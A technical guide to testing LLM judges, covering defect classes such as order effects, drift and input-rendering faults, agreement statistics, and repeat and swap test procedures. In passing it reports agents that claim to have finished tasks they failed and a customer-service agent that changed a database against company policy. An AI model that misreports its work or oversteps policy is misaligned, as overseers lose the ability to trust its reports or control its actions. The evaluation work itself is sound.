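# How to test an LLM judge: which defects each validity test can detect

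## What an LLM judge is, how it can fail and what a test of it can show

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the output of other AI systems. To check whether a chatbot's answers are correct or a coding agent finished its task, a developer sends each output to the judge with grading instructions, and the judge returns a score or a choice. The usual reason for using an LLM judge is that human graders are slow and expensive and the volume of evaluations keeps growing, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *LLM judges on trial*.

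*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of LLM judges. In it, GPT-4 graded chatbot answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench and agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. Using LLM judges is now routine. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey by a vendor of agent software, 53.3% of the organisations that run evaluations reported using them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) counted 7 healthcare studies that used them in 2024, 81 in 2025 and 46 in the first two months of 2026.

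An LLM judge can grade wrongly. AISI notes that some studies suggest judges favour models from their own family, longer answers or certain keywords. Random errors on single items average out over a large evaluation, but biases like these do not, so the judge itself needs testing.

### The judge is a whole configuration

People tend to name a judge by its model, but the model alone does not fix the verdicts. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, define a judge as six things together:

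- the checkpoint, meaning one exact version of the model's weights;
- the chat template, which wraps the prompt in the markup the model expects;
- the rubric, or grading instructions;
- the decoder, whose settings govern how the model picks each next word;
- the parser, the code that extracts a verdict from the model's text;
- the serving backend, the software that runs the model.

Changing any one of them gives you a new judge. The same researchers ran one model, Qwen2.5-32B, on 102 pairs of answers under two wordings of the criterion. It chose the better answer in 82.4% of pairs with the neutral wording and 58.8% with a stricter one (a tie counted as a miss). Validating the judge with the first prompt therefore gives little evidence of how well it works with the second.

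In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) therefore ask evaluators to record a long list of details, including the model version, the date of access, the decoding settings, each part of the prompt and how the final score is produced.

Judges also differ in what they read. In pairwise judging, the judge reads a question and two answers, such as two explanations of why ice floats, and picks the better one or calls a tie. In pointwise judging, it grades one answer alone. With a template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, the judge uses a whole number from 1 to 10 to grade an answer for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In reference-based judging, the judge also reads a known good answer, so a judge of mathematics reads the problem, the correct solution and the attempt.

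In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Zheng and colleagues warned that pointwise scores can miss small differences between answers and may shift more when the judge model changes. A reference solution takes effort to write but can help a great deal. On ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the plain prompt and in 3 of 20 when given a reference solution.

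### Reliability and validity

A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict when the judgment is repeated, and valid if its verdict tracks the construct, which is the property the evaluation is meant to measure, such as correctness or harmfulness. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a thermometer stuck at one reading. The thermometer gives the same number however often it is read, even if it is shaken or turned upside down, but that number has nothing to do with the temperature.

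Real judges also get stuck on one score. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had two successive versions of the model Mistral-Small score 300 machine-learning research proposals, and the newer version gave 93% of them the same score. Every response parsed, and the written justifications were specific to each proposal, so someone who read a sample of them would probably have thought the judge was working. When Zhang and Yang asked the model only to list defects, the number it listed still separated sound proposals from flawed ones. The fault was in how the model converted its assessment into a score.

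Chen and colleagues set two conditions for a valid judge. It must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the construct unchanged, and change its verdict when an edit changes the construct. They also prove that a judge's success on one condition places no limit on its success on the other. In their proof, a judge keeps its verdict with probability *s* on the first kind of edit and changes it with probability *r* on the second. The two probabilities can vary independently, so every combination is possible, including *s* = 1 with *r* = 0, where the judge never changes its verdict, like a stuck thermometer. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found in *Reliability without Validity* that some judges repeat their verdicts almost perfectly and still favour whichever answer comes first.

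Validity also depends on what the judge is used to measure, so the same judge may be valid for one construct and useless for another. For example, rewriting an answer in a formal register should change a verdict on its tone but not a verdict on its correctness.

### Nine classes of defect

A defect is any fault in the judge, its inputs or its reference labels that makes verdicts inaccurate measures of the construct. This report distinguishes nine classes of defect because different tests detect them.

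*Unstable verdicts* vary from run to run on the same input. How much they vary depends largely on the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

An *order effect* is a change in a judge's verdict caused by the order in which it reads the answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.7, one of the more accurate judges in its comparison, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers were swapped. Qwen3-1.7B, a far smaller model, changed 32%.

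A judge has a *surface preference* when the length, format or tone of an answer affects its verdict, even though none of these is the construct it is meant to measure. Zheng and colleagues tested for this by adding a rephrased copy of the list to the start of 23 answers that contained one, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 8.7%. All three models are out of date, but the padding test works on any judge.

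A judge shows *insensitivity* when its verdict stays the same despite a change in the construct it is meant to measure. Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims to go beyond their evidence, for instance by extending a result about one basin to all basins, and human annotators confirmed which edits made a claim worse. At thresholds where seven judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of harmless edits, they changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that made a claim worse.

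A judge with a *wrong standard* can tell good from bad but draws the line too low or too high. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of agents that operate a computer. The judges were commonly too lenient. They tended to accept an agent's claim that it had completed the task, and they accepted failed runs far more often than they rejected successful ones.

*Judge drift* is a change over time in how the judge scores the same items. It can happen without any action by the evaluator, because a provider can replace the model behind its interface without notice. Yitao Li (2026) examines this danger in *Who Drifted*. The direction of drift is not predictable. When Zhang and Yang moved from Qwen 3.5 to Qwen 3.6, scores on the same proposals became more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, although many people expect newer judges to be harsher.

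*System-dependent error* means the judge's error rates differ between the systems under comparison. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), Jiapeng Li compared judges' verdicts on two customer-service agents with the benchmark's record of success. One judge reversed a nine-point gap between the agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's reward ignores. This defect does the most damage to rankings because it can put the worse system on top.

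An *input or recording fault* lies in the software around the model. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the program that converted agents' records into text for the judge had dropped every structured tool call, so 53 of the 60 steps being judged appeared blank. The files still matched their checksums, which show only that the bytes are unchanged. Faults also occur at the output stage. Usami and colleagues had to exclude one configuration of the model gpt-oss because more than 1% of its responses yielded no valid verdict, although it chose the better answer 98% of the time.

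*Faulty reference labels* are errors in the labels a judge is measured against. When those labels come from imperfect human annotators, the test measures how well the judge agrees with the annotators, which may differ from how often it is right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) works out this point formally. Annotators also have surface preferences. Chen and colleagues built a simple predictor that uses only the surface form of two answers, and it reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, so a judge could match many of those votes without any grasp of quality.

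The classes overlap. When a change of version left Mistral-Small stuck on one score, the failure was judge drift by its cause and insensitivity by its effect. Unlike the other classes, input faults and faulty labels remain even with a better model.

### Four statistics on one table

Most tests against known or human labels start from a two-by-two table. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) includes one for a judge that marked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions as correct or incorrect. Two of the researchers also graded answers, with access to the official answer and the relevant documents. The figures are percentages of all answers.

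| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2 | 0.9 | 62.1 |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8 | 27.1 | 37.9 |
| Total | 72.0 | 28.0 | 100.0 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly good outputs that the judge labels good, here 61.2 / 72.0 = 0.85. Specificity is the share of truly bad outputs that it labels bad, here 27.1 / 28.0 = 0.97. Together they show that the judge applies a wrong standard, one that is too harsh. It passes only 3% of the bad answers but fails 15% of the good ones, often because an answer was true but underspecified, according to the paper.

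The Youden index, *J*, is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, here 0.82. It equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that cannot tell good from bad. *J* also governs what happens to reported scores. If *p* is the true share of good outputs, the judge reports

$$q = (1 - \text{specificity}) + J \cdot p,$$

which in the table gives 0.03 + 0.82 × 0.72 = 0.62, ten points below the human figure. The formula has a consequence for comparisons. If the judge's error rates are the same for two systems, a true gap of 10 points between them appears as a gap of about 8. The gap shrinks but keeps its direction. Once the error rates differ between the systems, that guarantee is gone.

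Raw agreement, the sum of the two matching cells, is 88.3%. Part of it is luck, because two raters who both say "correct" most of the time will often coincide. Cohen's kappa takes the luck out:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* the agreement that chance would produce from the two raters' label frequencies. Here *p_e* is 0.621 × 0.72 + 0.379 × 0.28 = 0.553, so kappa is 0.74.

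The correction matters most for a useless judge. A judge that calls every answer correct would agree with these humans 72% of the time, which looks passable, but its *J* and kappa would both be 0. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that such a judge would give any system an accuracy of 100%.

One weakness of kappa is that it depends on the mix of good and bad answers. If the legal judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same but 95% of the answers in the set are good, kappa falls from 0.74 to 0.35, while *J* stays at 0.82. So a kappa from one benchmark does not carry over to another, even when the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both.

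### What a test can and cannot detect

A test of a judge varies one thing, holds the rest fixed and computes a statistic. To look for an order effect, for example, the auditor swaps the two answers, keeps the question, prompt and model the same, and counts how many verdicts change.

An auditor might raise an alarm when the statistic passes a threshold, set so that a sound judge triggers a false alarm 5% of the time. If a defect leaves the distribution of the statistic unchanged, the defective judge also triggers the alarm 5% of the time, however many items the auditor tests. The test then has a structural blind spot for that defect. For example, tests that count unwanted changes of verdict can't detect a judge that always gives the same verdict, like a stuck thermometer, because its count is zero, the same result the auditor hopes to get from a sound judge.

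The feature that lets a test detect one defect often prevents it from detecting another. Frozen reference items, for example, are a fixed set of outputs with fixed human labels that the current judge re-scores at intervals. Yitao Li proves that, because the items never change, only a change in the judge can shift its scores on them relative to the labels. The set can therefore distinguish judge drift from a decline in the product. But if a new version of the product writes answers that mislead the judge in a new way, Jiapeng Li shows that the frozen items cannot reveal the error, because the set does not contain those answers.

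Other defects do change the statistic, but only slightly. More data makes these easier to detect because it increases the test's power, the probability that it detects a defect it is able to detect. Usami and colleagues gave judges two identical copies of an answer, where the only right verdict is a tie. If a judge wrongly picks a winner in 2% of such pairs and its errors are independent, the probability of seeing at least one error is 33% with 20 pairs, 87% with 102 pairs and almost 100% with 300 pairs.

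Qwen2.5-32B, under the strict wording, made no such error in 102 pairs of identical answers, which by the same arithmetic rules out an error rate above 2.9% at 95% confidence. But a judge that calls too many ties could also make no errors on this test. When one answer was better, the same configuration chose it only 58.8% of the time, and testing it on more identical pairs would not have revealed this.

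A poorly chosen statistic can hide most of a judge's error even when the data are adequate. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compared five judges with human experts. Grok 4.3 scored answers only 2 percentage points above the experts on average, compared with 6 points for Claude Opus 4.7, so by that measure it looked like one of the better judges. But its scores on single answers differed from the experts' by 13 points on average, the most of any judge. Its errors went in both directions and largely cancelled out in the first average. Collecting more answers would only have made the estimate of that average more precise. Averaging the absolute size of each error reveals the problem and requires no new data.

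Finally, a test that detects a problem seldom identifies its cause. When a judge disagrees with a human label, the judge may be wrong, the label may be wrong, or the rubric may be ambiguous, and *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a workflow with a different repair for each case. Telling these cases apart takes new evidence. For *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), people who could not see the benchmark's labels re-graded every item, within a subset of 990, on which at least one of two judges had contradicted the label. They also re-graded a sample of items on which both judges had matched the label, since those labels can be wrong too.

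## Checking what the judge reads and how its verdict is recorded

An auditor should first check the judge's input and its recorded output, because every later statistic depends on both. For example, agreement with human labels means little if the humans read an agent's whole run and the judge read a version with half of it missing. Repeating the judgment would not reveal the problem, since the same software would drop the same text each time.

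### A missing field that looked like a finding

Xia and colleagues found their missing tool calls in an experiment that tested whether a judge flags more errors in an agent's step when it can also read what happened afterwards. From each of 30 recorded runs, they took one step that the benchmark labels an error and an earlier step that it labels correct. The judge read each step in two packets of text, a short one that ended at that step and a full one that continued to the end of the run. It judged every packet twice, and a step counted as flagged in a packet only if the judge called it an error both times.

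The first judge was Claude Opus 5. The table gives the number of steps it flagged, out of 30 in each cell.

| | Error steps, short → full | Correct steps, short → full | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls missing | 2 → 17 | 0 → 2 | 15 − 2 = 13 |
| Tool calls restored | 20 → 22 | 2 → 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 |

The renderer, the program that turns the record into text, copied only messages, so the 53 steps in which the agent made a tool call without writing a message came out blank. With those calls missing, hindsight seemed to help the judge a great deal. Once the researchers restored them, the judge found most of the errors without hindsight, and the 95% interval for the remaining difference between judging with and without hindsight included zero.

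No check in the pipeline flagged a problem. The packets matched their checksums, and two separately written programs reported that the data met all ten requirements in the study's plan.

The verdicts did not reveal the fault either. The judges could answer "cannot decide", and Claude Opus 5 gave that answer both times on all 26 blank error steps in the short packets, but the scoring counted these abstentions as "no error flagged". With the full packets, it had some evidence to use and flagged 14 of the same steps, which made up most of the apparent benefit of hindsight. GPT-5.6 Luna, another of the five judges, flagged 20 of the 26 blank error steps and 22 of the 27 blank correct ones. Those flags looked like ordinary verdicts, although the packets contained no action to judge.

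A high abstention rate therefore suggests that inputs are missing parts, but a low rate is only weak evidence that they are complete. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), judges of text and images could answer "N/A" when an input was impossible to assess, but GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL did so on only about half of the inputs with missing parts. Comparing each packet with its source record finds missing calls whether or not the judge abstains.

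### Four obligations and their tests

From this case, Xia and colleagues derive four obligations for the software that prepares a judge's input. Their term for evidence that an input meets its requirements is *input assurance*. The tests don't need a live judge. When a test has to show what the judge would have received, a stub takes the judge's place and logs the bytes it receives.

| Obligation | Direct test | What happened in the pipeline |
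|---|---|---|
| Required content survives rendering | Give the renderer a message that contains nothing but a structured tool call, then compare the call's name, arguments and position with the source | The renderer dropped every tool call |
| Each checker covers its requirements | Break each requirement in turn, in the file and at the stage it concerns | Both checkers accepted a tool result that answered no call |
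| A failed check stops later use | Make a check fail, then start the next stage anyway; no output from the failed run or an older one may reach the judge | The stub received a packet from a failed build |
| The judge reads the bytes last checked | Change a file after its last check; the pipeline must refuse it | The stub received a file that had changed after the check |

The first test should also confirm that the packet leaves out what the judge must not see, such as the benchmark's labels. Every test also needs a valid input that the pipeline must accept, because otherwise a checker that rejects everything would pass.

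The second obligation is easy to violate without noticing. One checker computed its expected hash from text it had already loaded, then compared it with a second hash of the same text, so the comparison could never fail. The third obligation matters because a failed build can write a defective packet and a matching hash.

The researchers studied only one pipeline, which they chose after finding the fault, so the study doesn't estimate how common such faults are. It does show that the input can be mostly blank even when the hashes match, the checkers pass and the verdicts look plausible.

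### Evidence that the judge never receives

A packet can match its specification and still lack information the judge needs. A common case is outcome-only judging, where the judge reads the user's request and the agent's final reply but none of the steps between them.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured the effect with a simulated customer-support desk. The test set held 100 correct runs and 300 runs with one planted fault each. Four of the six fault types left the final reply identical to the one in the correct run. For example, an agent might refund the right amount without first checking that the customer was eligible.

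A judge with 14 billion parameters that read only the request and the reply still flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. This looks like partial detection, but the judge had no way to detect them. Mohammadi exposes the problem with a statistic called paired discrimination:

$$\Delta = \text{flag rate on faulty runs} - \text{flag rate on the correct runs they came from}.$$

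Here Δ was zero for all four types because the judge's input was the same in both runs of each pair. The judge flagged some kinds of reply often, whether or not the run was faulty. For instance, it flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds but none of the 50 correct runs in three other scenarios. A judge that sees only the outcome therefore cannot detect a fault that leaves the reply unchanged, and the usual statistic, the share of faults flagged, hides this.

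The same model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs when it could read every step and was told to check each one. In a follow-up, Mohammadi showed it every step but asked only about the reply, and Δ fell from 1.00 to 0.69. So the judge needed both the steps and an instruction to check them. Even the step-checking judge rarely compared the reply with the steps. When the agent's reply contained an invented promise, the judge caught all 8 cases with one wording but only 1 of the 42 cases with the other three wordings.

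Source documents matter in the same way. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that retrieved three passages and then answered that it could not determine the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that read only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also read the passages, it flagged the answer because one passage gave a price range per square foot.

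Kumar and colleagues then ran three judges on 1,100 claims with human labels. Balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity, 0.5 by chance) was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The Youden index rose from at most 0.17 to at least 0.55. Without the document, the most expensive judge did hardly any better than the cheapest, though it cost 10 to 17 times as much.

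Extra material can also do harm. When Kumar and colleagues attached another item's source, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The share of real errors caught also rose, from 61% to 76%, because the judge flagged more of everything. An auditor who counted only the errors caught could therefore mistake a bug that paired answers with the wrong documents for an improvement.

Giving the judge a correct reference answer helped on questions with one right answer. On news summaries, where many answers are acceptable, adding a reference summary to the article cut balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618. Kumar and colleagues think the judge marked accurate sentences as errors because the reference omitted them.

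A judge can receive a complete input and still be invalid. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), people labeled 120 customer-service episodes, including 11 in which the agent had changed the database against company policy. GPT-4.1-mini passed 10 of the 11 after reading the full transcript, and all 11 when it also had the policy. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, passed 6 without the policy. When given the policy, it failed all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that were correct in every respect. Input checks cannot detect this kind of insensitivity or wrong standard, because the text arrived intact.

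### Text cut short on the way

Truncation is harder to spot than a blank step because most of the text is still there. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, reports that a judging script had an undisclosed limit that cut reference answers at 300 characters and model answers at 500. Pall removed the limit and reran the judge on the 449 affected items. The judge changed 52 verdicts, 19 to correct and 33 to incorrect, so the errors had partly cancelled in the average. The script now checks that each item's whole prompt fits in the model's context window.

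A fixed character limit affects some tasks more than others. In Im's experiment, a model that had to approve each database change read only the first 800 characters of each message. In the retail tasks, 59% of tool results exceeded that limit, compared with 28% in the airline tasks. In one episode, the order's status began at character 950, and the model rejected a legitimate change five times because it could not confirm the status.

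Truncation can also spoil the test items. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, had a model write wrong answers in Turkish, then asked judges to choose between each one and a correct answer. One judge, GLM, chose correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 96% on an English benchmark. The gap persisted when the sample grew from 50 items to 500. Ballı found a plausible explanation in the judge's training data, and an experiment with a different model writing the wrong answers seemed to confirm an interaction between the judge and the model writing the answers.

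None of these findings were real, because the code that generated answers shared a limit of five tokens (word fragments) with the code that collected one-letter verdicts. The limit cut answers short, so 81% of the "wrong answers" were the start of a filler phrase such as "of course", and 12% were copies of the correct answer. When answer generation had its own limit, GLM's accuracy on items from the same writer rose to 100%. The replication and the larger sample had used the same broken items, so they made the false result more convincing. Ballı found the fault by reading the items.

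Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items for each condition before computing anything. If a share *p* of the items is faulty, the number needed to see at least one with probability *C* is

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For 99% confidence this gives 13 items when 30% are faulty, 44 when 10% are, and 459 when 1% are. Reading a small sample is therefore enough to find common faults, but rare ones need an automatic check. If a script makes each wrong answer by editing a correct one, for example by changing a number, comparing the two strings shows whether the edit was made.

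### Verdicts that the software misreads

The parser can reverse a verdict that the judge got right. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a parser searched each response for "CORRECT" before searching for "INCORRECT". Since the longer word contains the shorter one, the parser recorded every "INCORRECT" as "CORRECT", and a small model appeared to answer every trivia question correctly. The researchers noticed because they had already read some of the model's wrong answers.

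More often, the parser finds no usable verdict. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) lists typical causes: a word in place of a number, a score outside the scale, a range such as "7–8", or a response that reaches its length limit before the score. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), one judge with a very small reasoning budget gave a readable verdict in only about 76% of calls. In the study's next stage, the software forced responses into a fixed format, and at least 99.8% of each judge's responses were readable. However, a correctly formatted response can still be empty, which is harder to notice than a parsing error. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found judges that returned such responses.

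Missing verdicts matter most when they are not random. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), only 1.6% of the scores from the judge Gemma-4-31B-it were missing, but the gaps affected 10.4% of the responses. They clustered in longer prompts and in two of the seven criteria, and running the judge again at temperature 0 reproduced them.

How an evaluator handles unreadable verdicts can change which system scores higher. Suppose a judge passes 60 of system A's 100 answers, fails 20 and gives no readable verdict on the other 20, while it passes 66 of system B's 100 answers and fails 34. A wins by 75% to 66% if the evaluator drops the unreadable verdicts, but B wins by 66% to 60% if the evaluator counts them as failures.

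Recording a default verdict is riskier still, because it hides which verdicts the software could not read. In the debate experiment of *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, two judges discussed their verdicts over several rounds, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 points. But the software recorded "A" whenever it could not read a first-round verdict, so some of the gain may have come from better formatting in later rounds. Nobody can now work out how much, because the software kept no raw responses.

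*JudgeSense* (2026) records verdicts, refusals and malformed responses separately, because a refusal is not a judgment and so should not be scored as a disagreement. When refusals are left out, judges that refuse different items are compared on different subsets, so the benchmark reports the number of pairs behind every figure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) had a fallback label, "unknown", and reported that it never occurred in 72,620 judgments. Counting fallback labels takes little effort and shows whether they could have affected the results.

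### What to log and compare

- Save the exact text the judge received and compare it with the source record, field by field. Count the tool calls, documents and messages in both.
- Record the length of each input before and after rendering, and whether the full prompt fitted in the context window.
- Record why each generation stopped, for the answers under test as well as for the judge's responses.
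- Keep every raw response beside the parsed verdict, and read a sample of the pairs.
- Count verdicts, abstentions, refusals, malformed responses and empty responses separately for each judge and each system.
- Write down the rule for missing verdicts and ties, then recompute the main result under another reasonable rule.
- Look for impossible totals, such as no failures from a system known to fail.
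- Read 15 to 20 complete items from each condition before computing any statistic.

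## Repeating the judgement and swapping the order

Once the inputs and recorded verdicts are sound, the auditor can test the judge itself. The two easiest tests to run need no human labels. Repeating the same judgment several times shows how much the verdict varies by chance, and swapping the two answers shows whether their order matters. The auditor should run both, because a verdict can change after a swap by chance alone.

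### Repeating the judgment

The auditor keeps the prompt, the settings and the answers fixed, then follows four steps:

1. Switch off response caching. If that is impossible, add a short meaningless string to each prompt, different every time, so that no stored response matches it.
2. Run the judge at least three times on every item, with the settings of the real evaluation.
3. Save every verdict separately.
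4. For each item, compute the share of pairs of runs that disagree, then average over the items.

Measuring a judge's noise takes more than one run, so *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three. If a repeated run returns a cached response, the judge looks perfectly consistent even if it isn't. *Pinned and Still Unstable* ran judges ten times per item at temperature 0 but did not rule out caching, so its figures are lower bounds on the disagreement between runs. On the benchmark Arena-Hard, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13% of comparisons on average. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate reached 9.7% on another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.

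The disagreements cluster on a few items. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Most of this noise averaged out over 500 prompts, and Gemini's top three systems were the same in all ten runs. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in at least 51% of the pairs of runs. An auditor who cares about rankings should therefore measure the disagreement rate and also recompute the ranking for each run.

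The number of repeats needed for a stable verdict depends on how close the two answers are. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini 50 times on each of 29 questions at temperature 1. The table shows how many runs a majority vote needed to match the majority verdict from all 50.

| Questions | Runs for a 90% match | Runs for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
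| 14 easy ones (under 10% of runs dissent) | 1 | 3 |
| 15 hard ones (10% or more dissent) | 15 | more than 50 |

A single run matched the majority verdict 86.6% of the time. Setting the temperature to 0 cut the share of runs that differed from the majority from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers, which makes this a hard test. The order of the answers also varied at random between runs, which may have caused some of the differences.

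A stable majority can still be wrong. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested Qwen3-1.7B on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs. The model judged 46.3% of the pairs correctly with one vote and 48.2% with five. Its runs tended to make the same mistakes, and voting only removes mistakes that differ from run to run.

### Swapping the order

The swap test also has four steps:

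1. Judge every pair in both orders, with the same prompt and settings.
2. Translate each verdict from slot to content. If answer X came second and the judge chose "B", record "X".
3. Sort each pair by outcome: the same answer won twice, the same slot won twice, the judge called a tie in one order only, or it called a tie in both.
4. Repeat each order at least twice, with caching off, to measure the noise.

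*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) classifies outcomes this way. Four judges compared summaries of 200 newspaper articles. When the judges had to name a winner, they chose the same slot twice in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong, because a judge that answers "A" both times has picked two different answers. Ambiguous labels cause a similar problem. Yagubyan uses "A" both for the first answer and for the answer that GPT-4o-mini wrote, and reports that GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge, favoured "A" on 21 of 29 questions. Yagubyan interprets this as a preference for the first answer but acknowledges that the judge may have favoured the answer its own model wrote.

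The letters used to label the options can also affect the judgement. *Your LLM Judge may be biased* describes an early experiment in which Llama 2 classified film reviews as "(A) Negative" or "(B) Positive" and leaned towards "(B) Positive". When the researchers swapped the meanings of the letters, it leaned towards "(B) Negative". It still preferred (B) when they listed (B) above (A), which suggests that it favoured the letter rather than the last position. When they used the letters P and N instead, its accuracy rose from 15% to 96% on negative reviews and fell from 100% to 75% on positive ones. Swapping only the answers keeps each letter in the same position, so a test has to vary the letters separately to distinguish a letter preference from a position preference.

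The prompt layout can reverse an order effect. Zarei and colleagues placed the article either before or after the two summaries. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the slot next to the article. When the summaries came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the second slot in both orders 3.6 times as often as it chose the first slot in both. When the article came first, it chose the first slot in both orders 52 times as often as the second. A swap test therefore has to use the same layout as the real evaluation.

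### Separating noise from an order effect

The rate at which verdicts change after a swap reflects both the order effect and random variation between runs. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of them for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. With one run per order, we can't tell how many of those verdicts would have changed if the judge had seen the same order twice.

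Repeats in both orders solve this. Suppose the judge must name a winner and its runs are independent. It picks answer X with probability *a* when X comes first and *b* when X comes second. Two runs in the same order disagree with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*) when X is first and 2*b*(1 − *b*) when X is second. The average repeat disagreement is

$$R = a(1-a) + b(1-b).$$

If the auditor takes one run from each order, they disagree when exactly one of them picks X:

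$$S = a(1-b) + b(1-a).$$

Subtracting gives

$$S - R = a^2 - 2ab + b^2 = (a-b)^2.$$

The difference is zero when order has no effect on the item, however noisy the judge is. Three cases show how it works.

| *a*, *b* | Repeat disagreement *R* | Swap disagreement *S* | *S* − *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.09 |

The judge in the top row is noisy but has no order effect, so its 18% swap rate comes entirely from noise. The judge in the middle row always picks the first answer, so it would get a perfect result on a repeat test alone. In the bottom row the swap rate is 42%, but only 9 percentage points of it come from the order. The square root of 0.09 is 0.3, which is the gap between *a* and *b*.

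The auditor averages *S* − *R* over all items to estimate the mean squared gap. In a small sample, this average can be slightly negative by chance. If the judge can also declare a tie, *S* − *R* equals half the sum of the squared differences in the probabilities of the three verdicts.

Comparing the repeat rates of the two orders does not replace this calculation. In a trial with 80 prompts, *Pinned and Still Unstable* found that repeated runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed 2.86% of the time in one order and 2.89% in the other. A judge that always picks the first answer would also have equal rates, zero in both orders. The study also found that the same model won overall in both orders. This is more informative, but it rules out only an order effect large enough to change the overall winner, and one model was clearly stronger.

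### Order effects that cancel across items

A common summary of the order effect is the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts won by the first answer. For one pair, averaged over both orders, the first answer wins with probability

$$\frac{a + (1-b)}{2} = 0.5 + \frac{a-b}{2}.$$

Positive and negative gaps cancel when averaged over many items. Suppose a judge picks the first answer in half of the pairs and the second answer in the other half, whatever order the answers are in. The mean of *a* − *b* is 0, the same as for a judge with no order effect, even though every verdict changes after a swap. The mean of (*a* − *b*)² is 1, because squares are never negative and so cannot cancel.

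Some real judges favor the first slot on some pairs and the second slot on others. In *BayesJudge* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the first slot in both orders for 38 pairs and the second slot in both orders for 68, so most of these cases cancel in the summary. Some of them may be noise. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first slot in both orders for one pair and the second slot in both orders for 794, so almost nothing cancels and the summary works well.

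Order effects can differ between items because they depend on what the answers contain. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports that judges called a tie in both orders when the two answers were identical plain text, but that order mattered when only one answer displayed citations.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports order effects of at most 0.04 in five judges and calls them negligible. Its test used identical answers and allowed ties, so it could have missed an order effect that appears only when the answers differ. Swapping the order of answer pairs from the evaluation itself avoids this problem.

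### Judges that are stable but follow the order

Norman and colleagues measured the order effect of 21 judges on MT-Bench using the summary just described. The effect ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. To measure repeat reliability, they also ran 17 of the judges three to five times on each item, at temperature 0 with caching off. They then computed Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that is 1 when all runs agree.

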